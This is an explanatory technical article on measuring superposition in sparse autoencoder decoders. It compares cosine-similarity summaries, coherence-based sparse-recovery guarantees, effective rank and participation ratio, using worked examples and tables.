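# Measuring superposition in sparse autoencoder decoders: cosine similarity, effective rank and uniformity loss

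## What is a sparse autoencoder's decoder, and what does superposition mean for it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The SAE's decoder is a list of directions in the larger model's activation space, each ideally standing for one property of the input. It has more directions than the space has dimensions, so some of them have to overlap. Researchers measure the overlap with cosine similarity, which compares directions pair by pair; effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the whole list uses; and uniformity loss, which grows when directions bunch together.

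### Features as directions

When a language model reads a token (a word or piece of a word), each layer produces a vector of n numbers, called the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model with n = 512. The individual numbers, or neurons, are poor units for explaining the model. For example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

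SAE researchers assume that a direction is the better unit. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and its direction is the vector that the model adds to the activation when the property is present. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The best-known evidence is the arithmetic of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The assumption has exceptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes representations of days and months that lie on circles in a plane, which no single direction can capture.

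A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if small cosines are acceptable, the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses such directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions. Earlier researchers had speculated about this, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a network small enough to inspect completely.

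Their toy network takes a list of feature values, compresses it into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, and tries to recover the list by applying the transpose of W, a bias, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the features stored and their arrangement depended on how often features were active. When all five were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

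The cost of packing is interference. Anyone who reads off one feature along its direction also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. For a version of the network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss approximately as

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the direction of feature i and I_i its importance. The first term falls when the network represents a feature; the second rises when directions overlap. In this linear case a feature beyond the available dimensions never repays its interference. The ReLU changes the balance because it deletes negative interference whenever a single feature is active, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference too. Rare features seldom collide, so the errors that remain are infrequent.

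*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power. Let p be the probability that a feature is active. With a cubic activation, more than n³ features and a small enough p, the best overlapping arrangement reduces the error by order p·n³, while perpendicular arrangements and linear networks reduce it by at most order p·n.

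In a similar experiment, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found no superposition when the network had a dimension for every feature. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each absent 99 percent of the time, every feature overlapped slightly with very many others instead of forming neat pairs. This is a better picture of a language model than a pentagon is, though Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of their toy geometry would carry over to real networks.

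### The autoencoder, step by step

The experimenter knows the features in the toy model, but in a language model must infer both their directions and their strengths from activations alone. An SAE does this with a dictionary of m latents, where m is usually much larger than n. Each latent is a learned unit with an encoder entry that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction.

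The encoder comes first. For an activation x it computes a strength for each latent j,

z_j = ReLU(e_j · (x − b) + c_j)

where e_j is the latent's encoder vector, c_j its threshold-setting bias, and b an offset common to all latents. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + z_1 d_1 + … + z_m d_m = b + Dz

The decoder D is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Column d_j is the decoder direction of latent j. Training adjusts the entries of D to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

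Squared error alone would let the SAE use every latent a little on every input, so the SAE also needs a sparsity rule. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which adds a term proportional to total activation, λ(z_1 + … + z_m), to the loss. The other common rule, TopK, keeps the K largest encoder outputs on each input and sets the rest to zero. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of the latents that do fire. If the right answer is a single latent at strength 2, the loss (2 − z)² + λz is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2, which is slightly too low.

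Training also holds every decoder direction at length one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, one can lengthen a column and shrink its activation by the same factor without changing the reconstruction. Without the constraint, doubling d_j and halving z_j would therefore halve z_j's contribution to an L1 penalty. Unit length also makes the inner product of two columns equal to their cosine, so the Gram matrix DᵀD contains the cosines between all pairs of decoder directions.

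If any part of an SAE resembles the model's own geometry, it should be the decoder, which is the reason to study its directions rather than the encoder's. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues in a comment published with it, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent. In his explanation, an encoder vector has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas a decoder vector has to approximate the feature's direction.

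### One reconstruction by hand

In an example with n = 2 and m = 3, the decoder directions are 120 degrees apart: d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and d_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. Each encoder vector equals its latent's decoder direction, and all biases are zero.

Suppose only one feature is active, with strength 2 along d_1, so x = (2, 0). Its inner products with the three encoder vectors are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only latent 1 fires, at strength 2. The decoder then returns exactly (2, 0), so representing three features in two dimensions causes no reconstruction error in this case.

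Adding a second feature at strength 1 along d_2 changes the activation to (1.5, 0.87) and the inner products to 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Latent 1 fires too weakly, latent 2 does not fire although its feature is present, and the reconstruction (1.5, 0) has a squared error of 0.75. A better encoder cannot fix this for every pair of features. For latent 1 to be unaffected by feature 2, e_1 would have to be perpendicular to d_2. For it to be unaffected by feature 3 as well, e_1 would also have to be perpendicular to d_3, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both.

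When all three features are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero. Shi and colleagues note that the activation is then identical to that of an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart. The same three directions can therefore work perfectly or fail completely depending on which features occur together, and cosines alone don't measure co-occurrence.

### The model's superposition and the decoder's

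When m exceeds n, the directions in D cannot all be perpendicular, because any n mutually perpendicular directions span the space and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of m(m − n)/n for the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct directions. The triangle reaches this bound, with six ordered pairs contributing 0.25 each, for a total of 1.5.

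Elhage and colleagues count a linear representation as superposed when its WᵀW is not invertible. By this test, every SAE decoder with m greater than n is superposed, even an untrained one with random directions, because DᵀD has m rows but a rank of at most n. Since superposition in this sense follows from the decoder's size, only the amount and pattern of overlap between its directions can be informative.

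Researchers care about superposition in the model itself, meaning how the directions of its own features overlap. They can't observe this directly in a language model because nobody has a list of its features. Even the definition of a feature is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively favored "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron". One matrix multiplication is enough to compute the overlap among an SAE's decoder directions, but this overlap is evidence about the model only to the extent that the SAE has found the model's features.

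There are reasons to doubt that a trained SAE fully recovers superposed features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) distinguishes the claim that sparse coding can recover these features in principle, for which there are theoretical arguments, from the claim that trained SAEs do recover them. Shi and colleagues report that 94 percent of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in a second SAE trained from a different random initialization. This agreement is some evidence of recovery, but two runs with the same objective can make the same mistakes.

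Bricken and colleagues saw a risk that superposition would continue "all the way down", with several features sharing a latent as they had shared a neuron, but they expected the sparsity rule to work against it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that some superposition remains in the dictionary itself, because a sparse mixture of simpler "meta-latents" can often approximate a single latent.

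### How trained SAEs go wrong

Most known distortions come from the pressure to keep few latents active. The standard measure is L0, the average number of latents active per input. If an SAE activates 30 latents on one token and 50 on the next, its L0 over the two is 40. TopK fixes L0, while an L1 penalty influences it through its coefficient λ.

Splitting divides one feature among several latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. A large SAE may have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation marks in general. Each specific latent's decoder direction then contains part of the general punctuation direction, which makes these decoder directions more similar to one another.

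Researchers disagree about whether feature splitting is an error. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. They thought the model probably does treat some of these cases separately, because doing so allows sharper predictions of the next word. But splitting can also appear when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset built from exactly two features in 100 dimensions, on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

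In composition, the SAE merges independent features into one latent. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a "red triangle" latent, which represents with one activation what separate "red" and "triangle" latents would represent with two. If the model stores red, triangle and square in perpendicular directions with equal strength, then an SAE with one latent for red triangles and another for red squares has two decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though the model's own feature directions don't overlap.

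Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over a general feature on inputs where both apply, is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a latent in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B that appeared to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead and supplied the "starts with S" information through its own decoder direction. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, the incentive for absorption exists whenever one concept implies another. Absorption can be measured by counting the cases that specific latents take over. In the worked example of *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the general latent covers seven of ten cases and more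 specific latents cover the other three, so absorption is 30 percent.

A dead latent never or almost never fires, so its activation might stay at zero across millions of tokens. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90 percent of latents can die in very large SAEs without countermeasures, and one dictionary of 34 million latents had only about 12 million live ones. Dead latents affect any measure computed from weights, because their columns remain in D and count toward its cosines even though they contribute nothing to the reconstruction. The decoder alone may also not reveal a problem of this kind. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these had almost identical encoder vectors but different decoder directions.

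Columns of D can overlap because of the dictionary's size, the model's own features or faults in the SAE, and cosine similarities alone don't show how much each contributes. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the size of one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, even a perfectly spread decoder has a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.04. Overlap beyond what the dictionary's size makes unavoidable is called crowding. Some crowding may reflect the model, whose own features for commas and periods may well lie close together. Some may come from latents that split, merged or absorbed features the model keeps apart.

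## How is the similarity of decoder directions turned into a single number?

Pairwise measures of crowding all start from the Gram matrix G = DᵀD, the table of cosines between decoder directions. G is symmetric and its diagonal entries are all 1, so the m(m − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal contain all the information. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the rows of G are (1, −0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1).

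A decoder with 16,384 latents has 134,209,536 distinct pairs of directions. At four bytes per entry, the full matrix of pairwise similarities takes about a gigabyte, but for a million latents it would take four terabytes. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, computes the matrix in blocks, so memory grows in proportion to the number of latents instead of its square.

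### Five summaries

The most common summary is the mean absolute cosine over all pairs:

c_dec = (2 / (m(m − 1))) Σ_{i<j} |d_i · d_j|

The name c_dec comes from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who use the metric in *Sparse but Wrong* to look for a suitable L0. They reason that an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes pieces of the same features into many latents, so the latents' directions share components.

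Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, call the same quantity "decoder orthogonality", although a lower score means the directions are closer to orthogonal. For n = 1,024, their SAEs scored 0.0371 with 4,096 latents, 0.0389 with 8,192 and 0.0408 with 12,288. They took the last score as confirmation that the learned directions are "structurally independent rather than redundant". That conclusion is too strong, because random directions in 1,024 dimensions average only about 0.025.

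The mean squared cosine replaces the absolute value with a square:

q = (1 / (m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} (d_i · d_j)²

Squaring gives more weight to large overlaps. One pair with a cosine of 0.5 adds as much to q as 25 pairs with a cosine of 0.1, but only as much to c_dec as five such pairs. The mean squared cosine also has an exact lower limit, the Welch floor (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), which is the bound on the sum of squared cosines divided by the number of ordered pairs. Because a square is smooth, q is convenient to minimize. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso spread out their artificial features with 100 steps of gradient descent on the sum of squared cosines.

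Coherence keeps only the worst pair:

μ = max_{i≠j} |d_i · d_j|

Between the average over all pairs and the single worst pair lies the mean of each direction's largest absolute cosine:

ρ_mm = (1/m) Σ_i max_{j≠i} |d_i · d_j|

ρ_mm describes how close a typical latent is to its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it in SynthSAEBench to state how much superposition their artificial data contain. Their 16,384 features in 768 dimensions have a ρ_mm of about 0.15, which they estimate is the level that a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Comparing ρ_mm between dictionaries of different sizes needs care, because adding directions will bring nearest neighbours closer even if nothing is wrong with the dictionary.

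The share of latents with a near-copy is the easiest summary to interpret. Latent i has a near-copy if another latent points almost the same way, meaning that max_{j≠i} d_i · d_j exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. The threshold is arbitrary, and a dictionary full of pairs at 0.89 would score zero with a threshold of 0.9.

For any decoder with unit-length columns, four of these numbers come in a fixed order:

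c_dec ≤ √q ≤ ρ_mm ≤ μ

In the triangle, all four numbers equal 0.5 because every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount. The numbers differ more when the overlap varies more between pairs.

### One duplicate among 134 million pairs

The table gives approximate scores for a decoder with 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions and for three altered versions of it. In the first, one direction is an exact copy of another. The second has only 8,192 different directions, each appearing twice. The third has no copies, but every direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with one common direction.

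| Summary | Random start | One duplicated pair | Every latent duplicated | Shared component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute cosine, c_dec | 0.0288 | 0.0288 | 0.0289 | 0.044 |
| Mean squared cosine, q | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | 0.0028 |
| Mean largest cosine, ρ_mm | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Share of latents above 0.9 | 0% | 0.01% | 100% | 0% |
| Coherence, μ | 0.21 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |

The duplicated pair contributes 1/134,209,536, or about 0.0000000075, to the mean absolute cosine, so the mean is unchanged to several decimal places. Coherence rises to 1, but it would also be 1 if every latent had a copy, so it can't distinguish a single duplicated pair from a dictionary that is half redundant.

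The mean also does badly on the fully duplicated decoder. Only one of each latent's 16,383 neighbours is its copy, so c_dec rises by just 0.00006. Anyone who looked only at c_dec would miss that half the latents are redundant, which is obvious from the nearest-neighbour measures.

A shared component, by contrast, raises each pair's cosine by about 0.2² = 0.04 on average, a small change that affects every pair. The mean absolute cosine goes up by half and the mean squared cosine doubles, while coherence barely changes and no latent comes near the 0.9 threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso were looking for this kind of change in *Sparse but Wrong*, so a mean was a sensible choice there, though it would be a poor one for finding duplicates. It makes sense to report both c_dec and ρ_mm because they fail in different cases.

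### Signed and absolute cosines

Averaging cosines without taking absolute values gives a very different measure. The signed mean can be rewritten as

(1 / (m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} d_i · d_j = (‖Σ_j d_j‖² − m) / (m(m − 1))

so it depends only on the length of the sum of all the columns. Imagine a decoder in which half the columns equal one direction v and the other half equal −v. The columns sum to zero, so the signed mean is −1/(m − 1), the lowest value it can take. Yet this decoder covers a single dimension, and its mean absolute cosine is 1, the highest possible. A low signed mean therefore says very little about crowding.

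Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took absolute values in c_dec for a more specific reason. In their experiments, latents picked up positive components of features that tended to occur together and negative components of features that tended not to, and both kinds of mixing should raise the score.

For nearest neighbours, the choice between signed and absolute cosine similarity is less obvious. Two opposite directions, d and −d, have a cosine of −1, so an absolute measure treats them as identical, while a signed measure treats them as maximally different. The signed version is better for finding redundant latents. An SAE can shift activation between two latents with the same direction without changing the reconstruction, but it can't do this with opposite latents, because activations are never negative and a latent for d therefore can't contribute −d.

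A measure of how densely the directions fill the space should instead count opposite directions as overlapping, because they share one dimension and partly cancel when both latents fire. For example, the toy model's pairs of opposite features are superposed, even though the ReLU removes their interference when only one is active.

Whether to take the absolute value of cosine similarity affects scores in practice. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain both a direction and its approximate opposite. A coherence near 1 may therefore come from opposite latents rather than duplicates. To remove the need for such pairs, the paper uses an activation function that keeps the K entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one column can serve both directions.

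Papers don't always make clear whether they average signed or absolute cosine similarities. Shin and Kim describe their score in the main text as a mean pairwise cosine similarity, but their formula takes absolute values. For random directions, the mean would be roughly zero with signed values and 0.025 with absolute values.

### Feature dimensionality

Elhage and colleagues needed a measure for individual features, to describe how their toy network divided its dimensions. Their feature dimensionality is

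‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the direction of feature i, Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length one, and the sum includes the feature itself. For a decoder with unit-length columns this becomes

1 / Σ_j (d_i · d_j)²

or one divided by the sum of squares in row i of the Gram matrix. The result is the fraction of a dimension that the latent has to itself. A direction perpendicular to all others scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, as does each member of an identical pair, because squaring removes the sign. In the triangle each direction scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and in the pentagon each scores 2/5.

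In the triangle and the pentagon, the dimensionalities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. In general, the dimensionalities of m latents in n dimensions add up to at most n, and the sum reaches n when the mean squared cosine is at the Welch floor. Every latent in a perfectly spread decoder has a dimensionality of n/m, which is 0.047 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions.

Feature dimensionality is worse at finding duplicates in a large dictionary than in the toy examples. In a random decoder of this size, a latent's squared cosines with all the others are tiny but sum to about 21. Adding its squared cosine with itself, which is 1, gives 22.3, for a dimensionality of 0.045. An exact copy adds another 1 to the sum and lowers the dimensionality only to 0.043. The measure is more useful for finding latents in densely populated regions, where many moderate overlaps add up.

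### Why coherence matters for recovering active latents

Coherence depends on only one pair of decoder directions, but it has the strongest theory behind it. Long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, signal processing researchers studied the closely related problem of finding the code z with the fewest nonzero entries such that Dz = x, given a dictionary D and a signal x. When m exceeds n, infinitely many codes reproduce x, and checking every set of active columns takes time that grows exponentially with m.

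Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, established a condition under which the sparsest code is unique. If a code with k nonzero entries reproduces x exactly, and

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then every other code that reproduces x has more than k nonzero entries.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) give the short proof in their review, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images*. For any p columns of D, the Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal, and the absolute values of the other entries in each row add up to at most (p − 1)μ. If this bound is below 1, each diagonal entry is larger than the sum for its row, so the columns are linearly independent. Any linearly dependent set therefore contains at least 1 + 1/μ columns. If two different codes, z and z′, both reproduce x,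 then D(z − z′) = 0, so the columns they use include a dependent set, and the codes have at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero entries between them. If z has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries, z′ must have more than that.

Under the same condition, two practical methods always find the sparsest code. One minimizes the sum of the absolute values of z's entries instead of the number of nonzero entries. The other, orthogonal matching pursuit, selects the column with the largest inner product with x, fits its strength, subtracts the result, and repeats on the remainder. Tropp's *Greed is Good* covers both.

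Overlap between decoder directions can make matching pursuit choose an inactive latent. Let the strongest active latent have strength s. Each of the other k − 1 active latents can reduce its inner product with x by at most μs, which leaves at least s(1 − μ(k − 1)). An inactive latent's inner product with x is at most μks, because each of the k active latents contributes at most μs. Matching pursuit therefore cannot choose an inactive latent if s(1 − μ(k − 1)) > μks, and rearranging this inequality gives the same limit on k.

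#### How many latents the guarantee covers

Coherence can't be smaller than the square root of the Welch floor, and this square root approaches 1/√n as the dictionary grows. With n = 768 the limit is about 0.036, so the guarantee requires k to be below (1 + 27.7)/2 = 14.4. The guarantee therefore covers at most 14 active latents, even for the best possible large dictionary in 768 dimensions.

Many SAEs use more active latents than this. SynthSAEBench's artificial data have this dimension and an average of 34 active features. Shin and Kim use 32 active latents with n = 1,024, where the limit for a dictionary of their size is 17. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 below 100 is very common among public SAEs, and argue that most SAEs should have a higher L0. Since the limit grows only with the square root of n, a guarantee for 32 active latents would need roughly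 4,000 dimensions, and one for 100 nearly 40,000.

Real decoders are also far from the minimum coherence. For the random decoder in the table, which has a coherence of 0.21, the guarantee covers only two active latents. A single pair with a cosine of 0.9 reduces that number to one, and an exact duplicate removes the guarantee.

Recovery can still succeed above the limit, because the theorem covers the worst possible combination of active latents. In some dictionaries that worst case does occur just past the limit. In the triangle, μ = 0.5 and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers one active latent. With two, the activation (1.5, 0.87) from the earlier example equals 2d_1 + d_2, but also d_1 − d_3 and −d_2 − 2d_3, which are just as sparse. Other dictionaries do much better than their coherence implies. According to Bruckstein and colleagues, if the entries of D are independent random draws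 from a normal distribution, any n columns are linearly independent with probability 1, and every code with up to n/2 nonzero entries is the sparsest one. For n = 768 that is 384 active latents. However, checking this property for a trained decoder requires a search over sets of columns, whereas computing coherence requires only the Gram matrix.

#### Differences between the theorem and an SAE

The theorem allows negative strengths, but most SAEs do not. In the triangle, 2d_1 + d_2 is the only one of the three codes without a negative entry, so requiring nonnegative strengths makes the answer unique again, even though the theorem's guarantee does not cover this case.

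However, a unique answer is of little use if the encoder can't find it. The SAE in the earlier example missed the second feature because its encoder computes every strength in one step, without subtracting what it has already explained. Nelson and colleagues call this simple encoder one of the main obstacles to applying the theory to SAEs. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents. Two SAEs with identical decoders could therefore have different active latents on the same input.

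The theorem also requires x̂ to equal x exactly, which SAEs never achieve. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) showed that a code can be recovered stably from a noisy signal when it is sparse enough and the dictionary has a favourable structure. But both results assume the dictionary is already correct, so low coherence in a trained decoder can't show that its directions are the model's features.

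Some later conditions depend less on the single worst pair. Tropp introduced cumulative coherence, the largest total overlap between any one column and a given number of others. If one pair has a cosine of 0.3 and all the rest have cosines of 0.036, ordinary coherence gives a guarantee for two active latents. Using the actual totals in the same argument for matching pursuit, instead of assuming that every overlap equals 0.3, extends the guarantee to seven.

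Nelson and colleagues use a condition related to the restricted isometry property. That property requires the squared length of Dz to stay within a factor of 1 ± δ of the squared length of z for every code z with at most k nonzero entries. For k = 2, the smallest possible δ is exactly the coherence. For larger k, δ also reflects how several overlaps combine. Checking every set of k columns is impractical, so they check only the sets that arise from codes the SAE produces. Unlike the summaries above, their condition therefore depends on which latents fire together.

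### Cosines between two dictionaries

Researchers also use cosines to compare two SAEs. For decoders D and D′ they compute DᵀD′, which has a row for each latent in D and a column for each latent in D′. A high cosine in this matrix suggests that both SAEs have learned the same direction, and doesn't indicate crowding within either one.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such a matrix to trace feature splitting. They trained SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents on embeddings of scientific abstracts, then matched each latent in a larger SAE to the most similar one in a smaller SAE. Some latents had almost identical matches, while others responded to only part of what their match covered, as expected if a feature had split. The matches became less similar as the total number of latents and the number active at once increased.

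With artificial data, decoder directions can be compared with the true features. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair decoder directions with true feature directions one to one, choosing the best overall assignment, and average the absolute cosines of the pairs to get the mean correlation coefficient. A higher coefficient means a closer match to the true features, whereas a higher c_dec means more overlap within one decoder. A nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.95 may therefore mean that a latent is redundant, if it compares directions within one decoder, or that a second SAE has reproduced the latent, if it compares directions between two SAEs.

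## What does effective rank measure, and what has it shown in trained dictionaries?

Effective rank describes the whole decoder rather than individual pairs of directions. One decoder's 16,384 directions might spread evenly through 768 dimensions, while most of another's lie close to a much smaller subspace. Del Giudice (2020), a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, describes the general idea as an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance.

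### Singular values

Each column d_j of D is a unit vector. For any axis u, the sum of the columns' squared components along u is Σ_j (u · d_j)². The largest singular value, σ_1, is the square root of the largest sum that any axis can reach. The next, σ_2, is the square root of the largest sum among axes perpendicular to the first, and so on until there are n axes.

Each latent's decoder vector has length 1, so its squared components along n perpendicular axes add up to 1. The squared singular values of a decoder with m latents therefore add up to m, and they show how this total is spread across the dimensions. If three latents share one direction and a fourth is perpendicular to them, the squared singular values are 3 and 1, so the singular values are √3 ≈ 1.73 and 1.

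The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It gives almost no information about a decoder, because a random decoder with 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions has rank 768, and so does one whose columns are all slightly perturbed copies of a single direction. Roy and Vetterli (2007) proposed a continuous replacement in *The Effective Rank*, because the integer steps of ordinary rank cause problems for algorithms that try to minimize it.

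### Three ways to count dimensions

Roy and Vetterli divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p_i = σ_i / (σ_1 + … + σ_n), and define

effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

The negated sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is larger when the shares are more even. The exponential turns the entropy into a count. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each share is 1/k, the entropy is log k, and the effective rank is k. If one singular value is much larger than all the others, the effective rank is close to 1. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses this definition for the weight matrices of language models.

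Other researchers compute the shares from squared singular values, σ_i²/m for a decoder, and then take the same exponential of the entropy. The participation ratio also starts from the squares but does without the logarithm:

PR = (Σ_i σ_i²)² / Σ_i σ_i⁴

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that both measures are Hill numbers, a family of measures that ecologists use to count species. The Hill number of order 0 counts every share above zero, order 1 is the exponential of the entropy, and order 2 is the participation ratio. Higher orders give less weight to small shares. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which analyses the effects of SAE latents on later layers, computes both the entropy version and the participation ratio because the entropy version is more sensitive to a long tail of weak components.

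For the three copies and one perpendicular direction, the entropy over σ gives 1.93, the entropy over σ² gives 1.75, and the participation ratio is 1.6. The three measures always follow this order from largest to smallest, unless the nonzero singular values are all equal, in which case the measures are equal too.

In a large decoder, the choice can determine whether a problem is visible. The table gives approximate values for the random decoder with 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions and for two altered versions of it from the comparison of cosine measures.

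| Measure | Random start | Every latent duplicated | Shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, entropy over σ | 763 | 759 | 758 |
| Effective rank, entropy over σ² | 750 | 733 | 680 |
| Participation ratio | 734 | 702 | 349 |

If each decoder vector has a cosine of 0.2 with one common direction, that direction has a squared singular value (σ²) of about 655, compared with about 21 for a typical axis. Roy and Vetterli's effective rank uses σ, which is 26 for the common direction and 4.5 for a typical axis. The common direction therefore makes up less than one percent of the sum of the singular values, and the effective rank drops by only five dimensions out of 763. The participation ratio, which uses σ², falls by more than half. Readers therefore need to know which formula a paper used to calculate "effective rank".

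None of the three does well on the duplicated decoder. Copying every latent doubles each σ² but leaves each one's share of the total unchanged, so the small decline in that column comes only from having 8,192 independent random directions instead of 16,384.

### Squared cosines and singular values

The participation ratio and the mean squared cosine q contain the same information. Adding up the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, gives

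Σ_{i,j} (d_i · d_j)² = Σ_i σ_i⁴

The left side is the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix G. The i-th diagonal entry of G² is the sum of the squared entries in row i of G, so the left side is also the trace of G² (the sum of its diagonal entries). A trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of G² are the squares of those of G. The nonzero eigenvalues of G are the σ_i², so the left side equals the sum of the σ_i⁴. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives the same equalities for what mathematicians call the frame potential of a set of vectors.

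Because the σ_i² add up to m, the participation ratio of a decoder is m² / Σσ_i⁴, so the sum of squared cosines is m²/PR. Subtracting the m cosines of directions with themselves and dividing by the m(m − 1) remaining ordered pairs leads to

q = (m/PR − 1) / (m − 1)

With three copies and one perpendicular direction, the formula gives (4/1.6 − 1)/3 = 0.5. Averaging the six pairs' squared cosines directly gives the same answer, since three are 1 and three are 0.

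A low mean squared cosine and a high participation ratio for the same decoder are the same finding in two forms, and a training penalty on q also penalizes a low participation ratio. The entropy versions of effective rank can't be computed from the mean squared cosine, because they depend on all the singular values and not just on the sum of their fourth powers. The spectrum doesn't determine the mean absolute cosine, c_dec, or the coherence.

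The participation ratio is also related to Elhage and colleagues' feature dimensionality, which is one divided by a latent's row sum of squared cosines. The dimensionalities of all latents add up to at least the participation ratio, because the average of the row sums' reciprocals is never below the reciprocal of their average. The three copies have a dimensionality of 1/3 each and the perpendicular direction has 1, so the total is 2, while the participation ratio is 1.6.

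### The Welch floor and tight frames

The identity gives a short proof of the Welch floor. There are at most n nonzero σ_i², and their average over the n dimensions is m/n. The average of their squares can't be smaller than the square of their average, so Σσ_i⁴ is at least n(m/n)² = m²/n, and the participation ratio is at most n. Putting PR = n into the formula for q gives the smallest possible mean squared cosine:

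(m/n − 1) / (m − 1) = (m − n) / (n(m − 1))

A decoder reaches the floor exactly when every σ_i² equals m/n. Its directions then form a tight frame, meaning that Σ_j (u · d_j)² is the same for every unit vector u. The triangle of directions 120 degrees apart is a tight frame with both σ_i² equal to 1.5. *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) calculates a frame potential of 9/2 for a tight frame of three unit vectors in the plane, the minimum for three such vectors. The triangle has the same total, with 1.5 from distinct pairs and 3 from the directions paired with themselves.

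For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the floor on q is 0.00124, and random directions average 0.00130. These values correspond to participation ratios (PR) of 768 and 734. For m latents in n dimensions, the ratio of a decoder's q to the floor is (m/PR − 1)/(m/n − 1), so it can also be computed from the spectrum.

A tight frame can still contain duplicates. For example, one set might have four directions in a plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, and another might have two perpendicular directions that each appear twice. Both sets have σ² values of 2 and 2, a participation ratio of 2 and a mean squared cosine of 1/3, which is the floor for m = 4 and n = 2. But half the latents in the duplicated set are redundant. That set even looks better on mean absolute cosine, at 0.33 against 0.47 for the evenly spaced set.

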